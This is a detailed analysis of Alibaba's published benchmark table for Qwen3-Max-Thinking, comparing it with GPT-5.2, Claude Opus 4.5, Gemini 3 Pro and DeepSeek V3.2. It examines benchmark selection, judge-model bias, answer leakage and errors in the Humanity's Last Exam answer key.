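| HMMT Feb 25 | Solve problems from a mathematics contest | **99.4** | – | 97.5 | 92.5 | 98.0 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | Do the same for the autumn contest | – | – | 93.3 | 90.2 | **94.7** |
| IMOAnswerBench | Solve olympiad problems with short answers | **86.3** | 84.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 83.9 |
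| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 80.0 | **80.9** | 76.2 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| HLE with tools | Answer the expert questions with search and code | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 40.8 | **49.8** |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions about the output | **75.4** | 58.0 | 70.4 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| MultiChallenge | Keep track of a conversation over several turns | 57.9 | 54.2 | **64.2** | 47.3 | 63.3 |
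| Arena-Hard v2 | Write answers that another model prefers | 80.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 66.5 | **90.2** |
| Tau² Bench | Help simulated customers, using tools | 80.9 | **85.7** | 85.4 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Call the right functions with the right inputs | 63.1 | **77.5** | 72.5 | 61.2 | 67.7 |
| Vita Bench | Handle everyday requests such as food orders and travel | 38.2 | **56.3** | 51.6 | 44.1 | 40.9 |
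| Deep Planning | Plan trips and shopping within a budget | **44.6** | 33.9 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 28.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 72.7 | **74.0** | 70.7 | 65.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini each have the highest score on five benchmarks, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking has it on four. Pairwise comparisons are less favourable to Alibaba's model than this nearly even count.

| Rival | Qwen ahead | Qwen behind | No score for rival | Gaps of one point or less | Qwen's largest lead | Qwen's largest deficit |
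|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 7 | 11 | 1 | 0 | Arena-Hard v2, 9.6 | Deep Planning, 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Arena-Hard v2, 13.5 | Vita Bench, 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 11 | 0 | 6 | Arena-Hard v2, 8.5 | Vita Bench, 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Arena-Hard v2, 23.7 | Vita Bench, 3.2 |

A gap of one point or less is no real evidence that either model is better. Excluding those gaps, Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads Claude on six tests and trails on eight, and leads Gemini on four and trails on nine. All the gaps with GPT-5.2 are larger than one point, but some are still very small. The 1.4-point deficit on HMMT February, for example, is less than half a problem in a 30-problem contest.

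### Knowledge and science

Qwen3-Max-Thinking comes last of the five models on MMLU-Redux, and on MMLU-Pro it beats only DeepSeek. MMLU-Redux is close to saturated, meaning that leading models score too near the top for the test to separate them well, and all five scores here fall between 92.8 and 95.9. Even so, Qwen3-Max-Thinking makes about three-quarters more mistakes than Gemini, with 7.2 percent of its answers wrong against 4.1 percent.

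Qwen3-Max-Thinking comes first on C-Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark, 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.2 ahead of GPT-5.2. DeepSeek also scores higher than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on this benchmark.

In science, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is about level with Claude Opus 4.5 and clearly behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It trails GPT-5.2 by five points on GPQA, or about 10 questions if Alibaba used the 198-question Diamond set, and that gap on its own could be partly chance. It trails by a similar margin on HLE without tools, which is stronger evidence because that exam has 2,500 questions.

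If Alibaba left out HLE's image questions, which its model can't read, the comparison would slightly favour Qwen3-Max-Thinking, because the text questions seem to be easier for models. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), on a later model from Moonshot, lists Gemini at 38.4 on the text questions and 37.5 on the whole exam, and Moonshot's own model at 31.5 and 30.1. The report also marks both of DeepSeek's HLE scores as text-only, which Alibaba's table does not show.

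### Mathematics and code

The case for parity is strongest in contest mathematics and programming. GPT-5.2 leads Qwen3-Max-Thinking by only 1.4 to 2.4 points on the three tests where both have a score. Qwen3-Max-Thinking narrowly beats Gemini on all three mathematics tests but trails it by 4.8 points on LiveCodeBench.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking ranks first on HMMT November only because the January table has no score for GPT-5.2. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the February 2026 announcement of a successor model, has a longer table with the same three American rivals. In that table, GPT-5.2 scores 100 on this benchmark, 5.3 points more than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and Claude scores 93.3.

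Mathematics scores are also open to contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a basic weakness of benchmarks whose questions never change. The HMMT problems of February 2025 were already public, so part of the 98.0 could reflect memorized answers.

The February table includes a better check, the 2026 AIME mathematics contest. It took place after January 23, the date of the model's snapshot, so the snapshot could not have trained on its problems. Alibaba lists Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 93.3, equal to 28 of the 30 problems. Claude has the same score, Gemini has 90.6 and GPT-5.2 has 96.7. These scores are good evidence that the model's mathematical ability is real and close to its rivals'.

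### Repairing software

SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real Python project and a description of a problem, then runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Qwen3-Max-Thinking solved 75.3 percent of the 500 problems, about 24 problems fewer than GPT-5.2 and 28 fewer than Claude. Each gap is roughly twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Alibaba's February table has three more tests of coding, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking trails GPT-5.2 on all of them.

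| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual, repairs in several programming languages | 72.0 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| SecCodeBench, secure coding | 68.7 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, work at the command line | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 22.5 |

The Terminal-Bench score is less than half of any rival's. The test software may explain part of the gap. Bai and colleagues ran Moonshot's model on Terminal-Bench with thinking turned off because the standard software did not work with how they managed its reasoning text. Alibaba has not said whether it had a similar problem.

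Reasoning does not always help with coding tasks. Bai and colleagues got their best SWE-bench results with thinking off, and the testing firm Vals AI found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored lower than the older Qwen3-Max on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Alibaba, however, reported that its SWE-bench score rose from 69.6 in September to 75.3.

### Instructions, and a test with another model as judge

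Qwen3-Max-Thinking does well at following instructions. On IFBench it is 12.9 points ahead of Claude, half a point ahead of Gemini and 4.5 behind GPT-5.2. On MultiChallenge it beats GPT-5.2 by 5.4 points and is within a point of Gemini, which leads.

Alibaba puts Arena-Hard v2 in the same group, but its prompts are open-ended, so there is no answer key. Instead, another language model compares two answers to the same prompt and selects the better one.

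Li and colleagues built the original version from 200,000 prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, such as specificity and complexity. They kept 500 prompts from the better-rated topics. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

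In the original procedure, the tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer each prompt. The judge writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale. Because judges may favour whichever answer they read first, the software repeats each comparison with the order reversed, which gives 1,000 judgments for 500 prompts. A statistical model then turns the judgments into a win rate against the baseline.

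This model is called Bradley-Terry. It gives each language model a strength, and the probability that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If the baseline has a strength of 1 and the scores in Alibaba's table are plain win rates, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 90.2 corresponds to a strength of 0.902 / 0.098, or about 9.2, and GPT-5.2's 80.6 to about 4.2. In a direct comparison, the judge would prefer the Qwen answer about 9.2 / (9.2 + 4.2) of the time, or 69 percent. By this rough conversion, the 9.6-point lead is substantial.

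It is less clear what the judge was rewarding. A judge can favour long answers, particular formatting, or text like its own, and Li and colleagues studied ways to correct for these biases. The newer software has an optional "style control" that accounts for features such as length. Having the judge write its own solution first is also risky, because if that solution is wrong, the judge may mark down a correct answer that disagrees with it.

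If the judge was GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5, any preference for its own family's writing should have favoured OpenAI's or Google's model rather than Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's training is a more plausible source of advantage. Alibaba used feedback from other models in the tool-use stage, and if it did something similar for ordinary answers, the model may have learned to write answers that such graders score highly.

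The result still has some value, because Li and colleagues found that the original test ranked 20 models much as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 93.2 percent. But a benchmark can rank models well overall and still misrank one of them, especially a model whose training resembles the test. The Arena-Hard lead is therefore good evidence that a model judge rated Qwen3-Max-Thinking's answers highly, but weaker evidence that people would. Alibaba left the benchmark out of its February table.

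### Tool use and planning

Alibaba presented the choice of tools as one of the model's main strengths, yet Claude beats Qwen3-Max-Thinking on all four tool-use tests. The gaps are 3.6 points on Tau² Bench, 9.8 on BFCL-V4, 15.4 on Vita Bench and 5.2 on Deep Planning. Gemini also beats it on the first three. GPT-5.2 scores lower than Qwen3-Max-Thinking on those three but beats it by 15.9 points on Deep Planning, the largest gap between the two models in the table. Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads on HLE with tools, the only agentic search test.

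The Qwen team created Deep Planning itself. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. In the travel tasks, the model has to look up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, then write a minute-by-minute schedule with all the costs. The database for each travel task has 7,708 records on average, and the model can discover some problems, such as a museum being closed on the chosen day, only by searching it. In the shopping tasks, a coupon can make a more expensive set of products the cheapest overall.

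Each model may make up to 400 tool calls per task and attempts every task four times. Programs check the results against fixed rules. A travel plan counts as correct only if it passes every check, so one scheduling conflict or budget overrun makes it fail.

| Model | Common-sense checks, travel | Tasks with all user requests met, travel | Travel plans fully correct | Shopping carts fully correct | Average of the last two |
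|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 45.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-Max with thinking | 64.0 | 61.7 | 13.8 | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.4 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 45.8 | 23.2 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is close to Claude and Gemini at shopping, and most of its deficit comes from travel. The common-sense score covers eight areas, including opening hours, routes and costs. Qwen got about five of the eight right per plan, and GPT-5.2 got about seven. Qwen's errors therefore seem to occur across the plan, not just in one difficult step.

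Reasoning also helped GPT-5.2 far more than Qwen3-Max. It added about 40 points to GPT-5.2's score of 4.5 and about 16 to Qwen3-Max's 12.8. GPT-5.2's score with reasoning is for the "high" setting, although Alibaba said in its news announcement that the comparison used the stronger "xhigh" setting. If GPT-5.2 would have scored higher on xhigh, the table understates the gap between the models.

Deep Planning is good evidence of a weakness, because its rules require little subjective judgment and Alibaba had no reason to design a test its own model would fail. An Alibaba model, Qwen-Plus, converts the written itineraries into a standard format before they are checked, and it could misread some of them. Such errors would not explain the difference in shopping, where the programs check the cart directly.

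### Long documents

AA-LCR is the only test in the table that uses long documents. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 68.7, ahead of DeepSeek and 2.0 to 5.3 points behind the others. On LongBench v2, which Alibaba added in February, the model scored 60.6, ahead of GPT-5.2 (54.5) but behind Claude (64.4) and Gemini (68.2).

The GPT-5.2 figure may come from Moonshot's tests, because the scores for all three rivals are identical to those in its report by Bai and colleagues. Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.2's high setting because at xhigh the model often wrote a free-form answer when the test required it to choose from a list of options. A lead over GPT-5.2 on this test is therefore weak evidence of a lead over GPT-5.2 at xhigh.

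### Do the rivals' figures match?

Alibaba's figures for GPT-5.2 are identical to OpenAI's own for GPQA, SWE-bench Verified, HMMT February and HLE with tools. The exception is HLE without tools, where OpenAI reported 34.5 and Alibaba lists 35.5. The difference favours OpenAI, so it does not suggest bias in Qwen's favour. Alibaba repeated the 35.5 in February. With OpenAI's figure, Qwen3-Max-Thinking trails GPT-5.2 by 4.3 points instead of 5.3.

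The Gemini scores of 91.9 on GPQA and 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified also match those in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

The figures are less certain where a rival has not published its own score. Bai and colleagues compared many of the same models, and several of their figures differ from Alibaba's.

| Test and model | Alibaba's table | Moonshot's report |
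|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 78.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.8 | 82.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 87.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| HMMT November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3 | 94.5 |

Some of these differences would change a result. With Moonshot's score for Claude on IMOAnswerBench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking would lead Claude by 5.4 points instead of trailing it by 0.1. With Moonshot's score for Gemini on HMMT November, Qwen's lead over Gemini would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.2. The differences don't all favour Alibaba, which suggests that they come from test settings and chance.

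The largest disagreement is 5.5 points. The only larger gaps between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and GPT-5.2 are Qwen's lead on Arena-Hard v2 and its deficit on Deep Planning. Many of the other gaps could be real, but differences in test setup could also produce them.

### Six footnotes

Six of the benchmarks in the table have footnote numbers: HLE with and without tools, Arena-Hard v2, Tau² Bench, BFCL-V4 and Deep Planning. Alibaba Cloud's copy of the post doesn't include the notes, so its readers can't tell whether HLE covered all the questions, which model judged Arena-Hard, or how Alibaba handled the disputed airline tasks in Tau² Bench. Qwen3-Max-Thinking placed first on four benchmarks, two of which are among these six.

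The Tau² Bench scores give an idea of how much such details matter. Alibaba notes in its February post that it applied Anthropic's proposed corrections to the airline tasks. In that post's table, GPT-5.2 scored 87.1, up 6.2 points from January, and Claude scored 91.6, up 5.9. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained only 2.5 points, to 84.6, so its 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.2 became a 2.5-point deficit.

The airline tasks can probably explain the whole of GPT-5.2's rise. OpenAI published 98.7 for the telecom tasks and 82.0 for retail. If the total is a simple average of the three parts, January's 80.9 implies 62.0 for airline:

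(98.7 + 82.0 + 62.0) / 3 = 80.9

February's score of 87.1 implies an airline score of about 81. These figures are estimates, because Alibaba may have measured the other two parts itself, but they are consistent with OpenAI's view that the airline answer key was poor.

With the corrected Tau² scores and the previously missing HMMT result included, Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads GPT-5.2 on 6 of the 19 benchmarks and trails on 13. The additions help it against Claude Opus 4.5, which it beats on both HMMT contests in February's figures. Overall, it leads Claude on 9 benchmarks and trails on 10.

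### The tests that Alibaba left out

Alibaba chose the 19 benchmarks and included several on which its model does badly. But of the ten results in OpenAI's opening summary of GPT-5.2, only GPQA and SWE-bench Verified are in the table. Some omissions are easy to justify, because Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't take tests with images, and AIME 2025 is too easy to distinguish between the best models now that GPT-5.2 has a perfect score.

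Other benchmarks would have been informative. The leading models differ widely on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 31.1 percent. GPT-5.2 solved 40.3 percent of the expert-level problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers. On GDPval, which covers work from 44 occupations, human experts judged GPT-5.2's output to be at least as good as a professional's in 70.9 percent of comparisons. SWE-Bench Pro uses four programming languages and is designed to be harder to contaminate than the Python-only SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6 percent on it, compared with 80.0 percent on the older test.

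Alibaba's February table makes it possible to check how much the selection mattered. It has 40 text benchmarks, of which 18 were in the January table and 22 were not. On the 22 additions, Qwen3-Max-Thinking beats GPT-5.2 on 3 and loses on 19. Against Gemini the result is the same, and against Claude it has 2 wins, 1 tie and 19 losses. These are some of the additions:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
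|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | Complete long tasks with many tools | 43.8 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
| MCP-Mark | Work with outside services such as GitHub | 57.5 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 33.5 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| BrowseComp-zh | Do the same in Chinese | 76.1 | 62.4 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| WideSearch | Collect many facts from the web | 76.8 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 57.9 |
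| Seal-0 | Answer questions when search results conflict | 45.0 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| MMMLU | Answer knowledge questions in many languages | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| PolyMATH | Solve mathematics problems in many languages | 62.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 64.7 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking trails by the most in agent work. Its results on the four web search tests here are very different from its result on HLE with tools, the only search test in the January table. GPT-5.2 leads by 15.2 points even in Chinese web search, despite Qwen's small advantage on Chinese exam questions.

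Search scores depend heavily on how the software manages a long history of results. Bai and colleagues list Claude at 37.0 on BrowseComp without this management and 57.8 with it, while Alibaba lists 67.8. The exact margins are therefore not very reliable, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking also trails on WideSearch and on both tests that involve using many tools.

Alibaba published the February table to promote a newer model, so it had less reason to choose tests that favored the old one. Eight of the 22 added tests concern languages, so the longer list gives that ability a lot of weight. Alibaba also may not have run all these tests by January. The January selection made its model look considerably closer to its rivals than the longer list does, but nothing shows that Alibaba hid bad results.

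### What "comparable" can mean

Averages make the difference between the two selections easier to see. The first row covers the 17 January benchmarks for which every model has a score, the second covers the same benchmarks without Arena-Hard v2, and the third covers the 22 benchmarks Alibaba added in February.

| Benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | DeepSeek V3.2 |
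|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, 17 tests | 71.4 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| January without Arena-Hard v2, 16 tests | 70.8 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 64.6 |
| Added in February, 22 tests | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 62.8 | not listed |

Averaging such different tests is crude, since a point may be much harder to gain on one than on another. Still, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's average on the January selection is within two points of each American model's and almost six points above DeepSeek's, so "comparable" is a fair description there. On the tests added in February, it trails all three American models by about eight points, a wider gap than the one between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 in January.

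The word therefore fits some abilities much better than others. In contest mathematics and instruction following, Qwen3-Max-Thinking was close enough to GPT-5.2 that a user might not notice a difference. Alibaba's own figures were a reason to choose GPT-5.2 for repairing software or planning a trip with many constraints.

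## January to December 2026: the top score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools

In Alibaba's January table, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 49.8 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools, ahead of all four rivals. VentureBeat described agentic search, the category that contains only this test, as arguably the most significant signal for developers. The 49.8 was not the best published score at the time. Alibaba also published a heavy mode score of 58.3, which probably was the best, but left out most of the information needed to compare it with a rival's.

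### Writing and marking the exam

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised HLE because leading models had begun to score over 90 percent on older knowledge tests such as MMLU. The organisers collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

Software first tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question advanced only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, who worked in two rounds.

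The finished exam has 2,500 questions. About 24 percent are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer, such as a number or a name. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so random guessing would score less than 5 percent on the whole exam (0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048). About 14 percent of the questions include an image.

A language model grades the responses because a correct answer can take several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, which extracts the final answer from each response and checks whether it matches the answer key. The grading model does not solve the question itself, so a correct answer gets no credit when the key is wrong.

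### What search and code add

To remove questions that a web search could answer, Phan and colleagues looked for ones that a model got right with search but wrong without it, checked these by hand, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find. On the remaining questions, a search is more likely to supply one missing piece, such as a theorem or a measured constant, than the whole answer. Code helps with long calculations. According to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, mathematics makes up 45 percent of the 2,158 questions without images.

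Tools raise every model's score, but by very different amounts. The figures below come from Alibaba Cloud, OpenAI, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6 | 50.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, standard mode | 30.2 | 49.8 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
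| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5 | 45.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.7 | 42.7 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, text questions only | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 comes entirely from tools, since it trailed all three without them. It may be unusually good at using tools on this kind of question, or Alibaba may have given it a more generous setup. Its weaker results on BrowseComp and WideSearch don't suggest a general advantage in search.

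### Two scores and a missing rival

Alibaba compared its model with GPT-5.2 Thinking and left out GPT-5.2 Pro, for which OpenAI had reported a score of 50.0 on December 11, 2025. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 49.8 in standard mode, which is 0.2 points lower, or five questions on the full exam. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the two scores are effectively equal. The model's leads of 4.3 points over GPT-5.2 Thinking and 4.0 over Gemini 3 Pro are unlikely to be due to chance, if all the models answered the same questions under similar conditions.

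Alibaba's model clearly beat GPT-5.2 Pro only when it used extra computation. It scored 58.3 in heavy mode, 8.3 points higher than Pro, and 55.8 with ordinary parallel sampling. OpenAI ran Pro at its highest reasoning effort. Neither company published how many tokens its system used per question, so the scores don't show which system used its computation better.

On January 27, the day after Alibaba's release, Moonshot published a score of 50.2 for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. That is 0.4 points above Qwen3-Max-Thinking in standard mode, again a difference that could easily be due to chance. Moonshot also compared its model with GPT-5.2 Thinking but not with GPT-5.2 Pro.

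VentureBeat described heavy mode and then reported Alibaba's score of 49.8 without explaining that it came from standard mode. A reader could easily conclude that heavy mode led GPT-5.2 Thinking by about four points, when Alibaba's heavy-mode score would make the lead 12.8. The article also said the exam has 3,000 questions, but it has 2,500.

### What a text-only model can be scored on

Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't read images, so it can't properly attempt 342 of the 2,500 questions. Without lucky guesses, the highest score it could get on the full exam is 86.3 percent. The table's footnotes are missing, so it is unclear whether Alibaba counted those questions.

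The choice makes a large difference. Assuming Alibaba tested only the 2,158 text questions, the table shows what the model would score on the full exam with the same number of correct answers and every image question wrong.

| Mode | Published score | Correct text questions | Equivalent score on all 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.8 | about 1,075 | 43.0 |
| Heavy | 58.3 | about 1,258 | 50.3 |

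By this strict count, standard mode would score slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and heavy mode would be about level with GPT-5.2 Pro. The count understates the model's reasoning ability, because the model loses points for lacking vision, but it is relevant to someone choosing a system for questions that include diagrams.

If Alibaba instead used the full exam, standard mode must have answered about 58 percent of the text questions correctly, and heavy mode about 68 percent. It is more likely that Alibaba used only the text questions. When Alibaba researchers retested the model without tools for a later paper, they used those questions and got 30.0, almost the same as the 30.2 in the January table.

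All the rivals' scores except DeepSeek's appear to cover the full exam. Moonshot reported separate scores for Kimi K2.5 on text questions (51.8) and image questions (39.8), which allows a direct comparison. On text alone, Kimi K2.5 would lead Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 2.0 points instead of 0.4. If GPT-5.2 Thinking also did 1.6 points better on text than on the whole exam, its score would be about 47, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead would shrink from 4.3 points to 2.7. That is less than twice the standard error, so it would no longer be clear evidence of a difference.

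### Searching when the answers are online

Anyone can download HLE's questions and answers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Papers and forum posts also discuss individual questions. A model with web access may therefore find the answers during a search, even if the exam wasn't in its training data.

A small leak would be enough to affect the ranking. Suppose a model can solve 48 percent of the questions properly, and its searches turn up the official answer to 4 percent of them. Without the leak, it would have missed about half of those, so its score rises by about two points, which is half of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. There is no evidence that this happened in Alibaba's test, but Alibaba did not say what it did to prevent leaks.

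Moonshot gave much more detail. In the notes to Kimi K2.5's model card, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces, Moonshot says it blocked access to Hugging Face. Kimi K2.5 still gained 20.1 points from tools, which suggests that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's similar gain need not have come from leaked answers. But blocking one site doesn't block copies and discussions elsewhere.

Moonshot's other settings show how many choices go into one score:

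- Kimi K2.5 could search the web, open pages and run Python.
- Its prompt included the current date, described the problem as very difficult and told the model that it must use tools.
- The context window was 256,000 tokens. When a run on HLE passed a set length, the software kept the model's reasoning but removed all tool results except those from the latest round.
- Moonshot ran HLE with tools once, whereas it averaged four runs on two other search tests.

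Removing old results matters because a long search can fill the context before the model reaches an answer. Moonshot counted such runs as failures on most of its other search tests, and doing the same on HLE would probably lower a model's score. The prompt matters too, especially because Alibaba promoted Qwen3-Max-Thinking for choosing its own tools. If Alibaba also told the model to use tools, the 49.8 would mostly measure how well it used them rather than whether it knew when they were necessary.

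Anthropic went further in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. It blocked a list of sources from both searches and page visits, according to a summary of its method also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript for signs that the model had retrieved an answer from a source about the exam, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens per question, and software condensed the context every 50,000 tokens.

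Alibaba Cloud's post on Qwen3-Max-Thinking does not specify the tools, blocked sites, prompt, context limit, number of runs or grading model used for the test.

### Errors in the answer key

The way HLE selected questions made wrong answers more likely. A question was kept only if the models' answers disagreed with the answer key, which can happen because either the models or the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80 percent of those with correct keys. The filter keeps 190 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 50 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Human reviewers then have to find the errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes per question and did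 not have to check an answer fully.

That article covers an audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit's design. FutureHouse used its literature-search agent, Crow, to compare the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. Independent experts also helped with the review. About 30 percent of the answers contradicted peer-reviewed work, about 50 percent had support, and about 20 percent depended on interpretation.

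Phan and colleagues responded with another expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which the experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the official answers. They put the rate for the whole exam at 15.4 percent. The experts may sometimes be wrong, so these are not exact error rates. But if most of the disagreements are real errors, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 85 percent.

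*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, examined all 2,500 questions. It comes from Alibaba itself, mostly from the company's wider research staff and partly from the Qwen team. Outside experts first checked each question, answer and written solution. Several models then made eight attempts at each question, which helped identify suspicious answers. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions without changes.

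For questions that seemed repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Another 689 remained uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge to check them. Together, the revised and uncertain questions make up 73 percent of the exam, but not all of them should be counted as faulty. Some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the uncertain questions may be fine.

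One error concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the second model would accept a draft if both models were identical. According to the official answer, the rate was below 1 because of small differences in how chips do the arithmetic. The method's own formula gives:

acceptance rate = min(1, P_target / P_draft) = 1

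Here P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to the same token, so they are equal when the models are identical. A model that answered 1 was right in theory but got no credit.

Zhai and colleagues ran models on the original and revised text questions without tools, averaging five attempts per question.

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 7.8 |
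| GPT-5.2, high effort | 33.4 | 43.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 11.5 |

The models rank in nearly the same order, but the gaps between them change. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over DeepSeek falls from 5.1 points to 1.8, while its deficit to GPT-5.2 grows from 3.4 to 5.1. Correcting the answer key can therefore change the gap between two models by more than three points, an amount equal to most of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking with tools. Nobody has published the January comparison with tools on the revised questions, so that lead could grow or shrink.

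The results also roughly indicate how many errors affected scores. On the questions whose wording or answer changed, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score rose 34.3 points, from 14.2 to 48.5 percent. If all of its 8.2-point overall gain came from these questions, they make up about 24 percent of the text exam (8.2 / 34.3). The same calculation for the other models gives 26 to 29 percent.

Alibaba had an interest in the outcome because its models were in the comparison, but the revision gave Qwen3-Max-Thinking one of the smaller gains. A more serious concern is that language models helped propose the corrections. The experts made the final decisions, but the new answer key may still favour answers that models tend to give, which would raise every model's score.

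Zhai and colleagues also compared each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. On the original exam, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had a calibration error of 66, against 45 for GPT-5.2 and 55 for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of zero would mean that confidence matched accuracy. On the revised questions, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's error was still 57, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust, at least on questions this hard.

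### How long the scores stood

Later records are hard to track because websites often mix scores with and without tools. The video-call company Zoom started *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because Scale AI's official leaderboard doesn't cover tool use. Zoom said that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would all answer incorrectly if asked for the top score.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of 49.8 in standard mode never held the record, because GPT-5.2 Pro was already ahead. By March 2026, several ordinary releases had passed it. Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* lists ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro at 54.2, Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1, GPT-5.4 at 52.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 51.4. The list's text-only label is unreliable, because the 50.2 it gives for Kimi K2.5 is Moonshot's score for the full exam.

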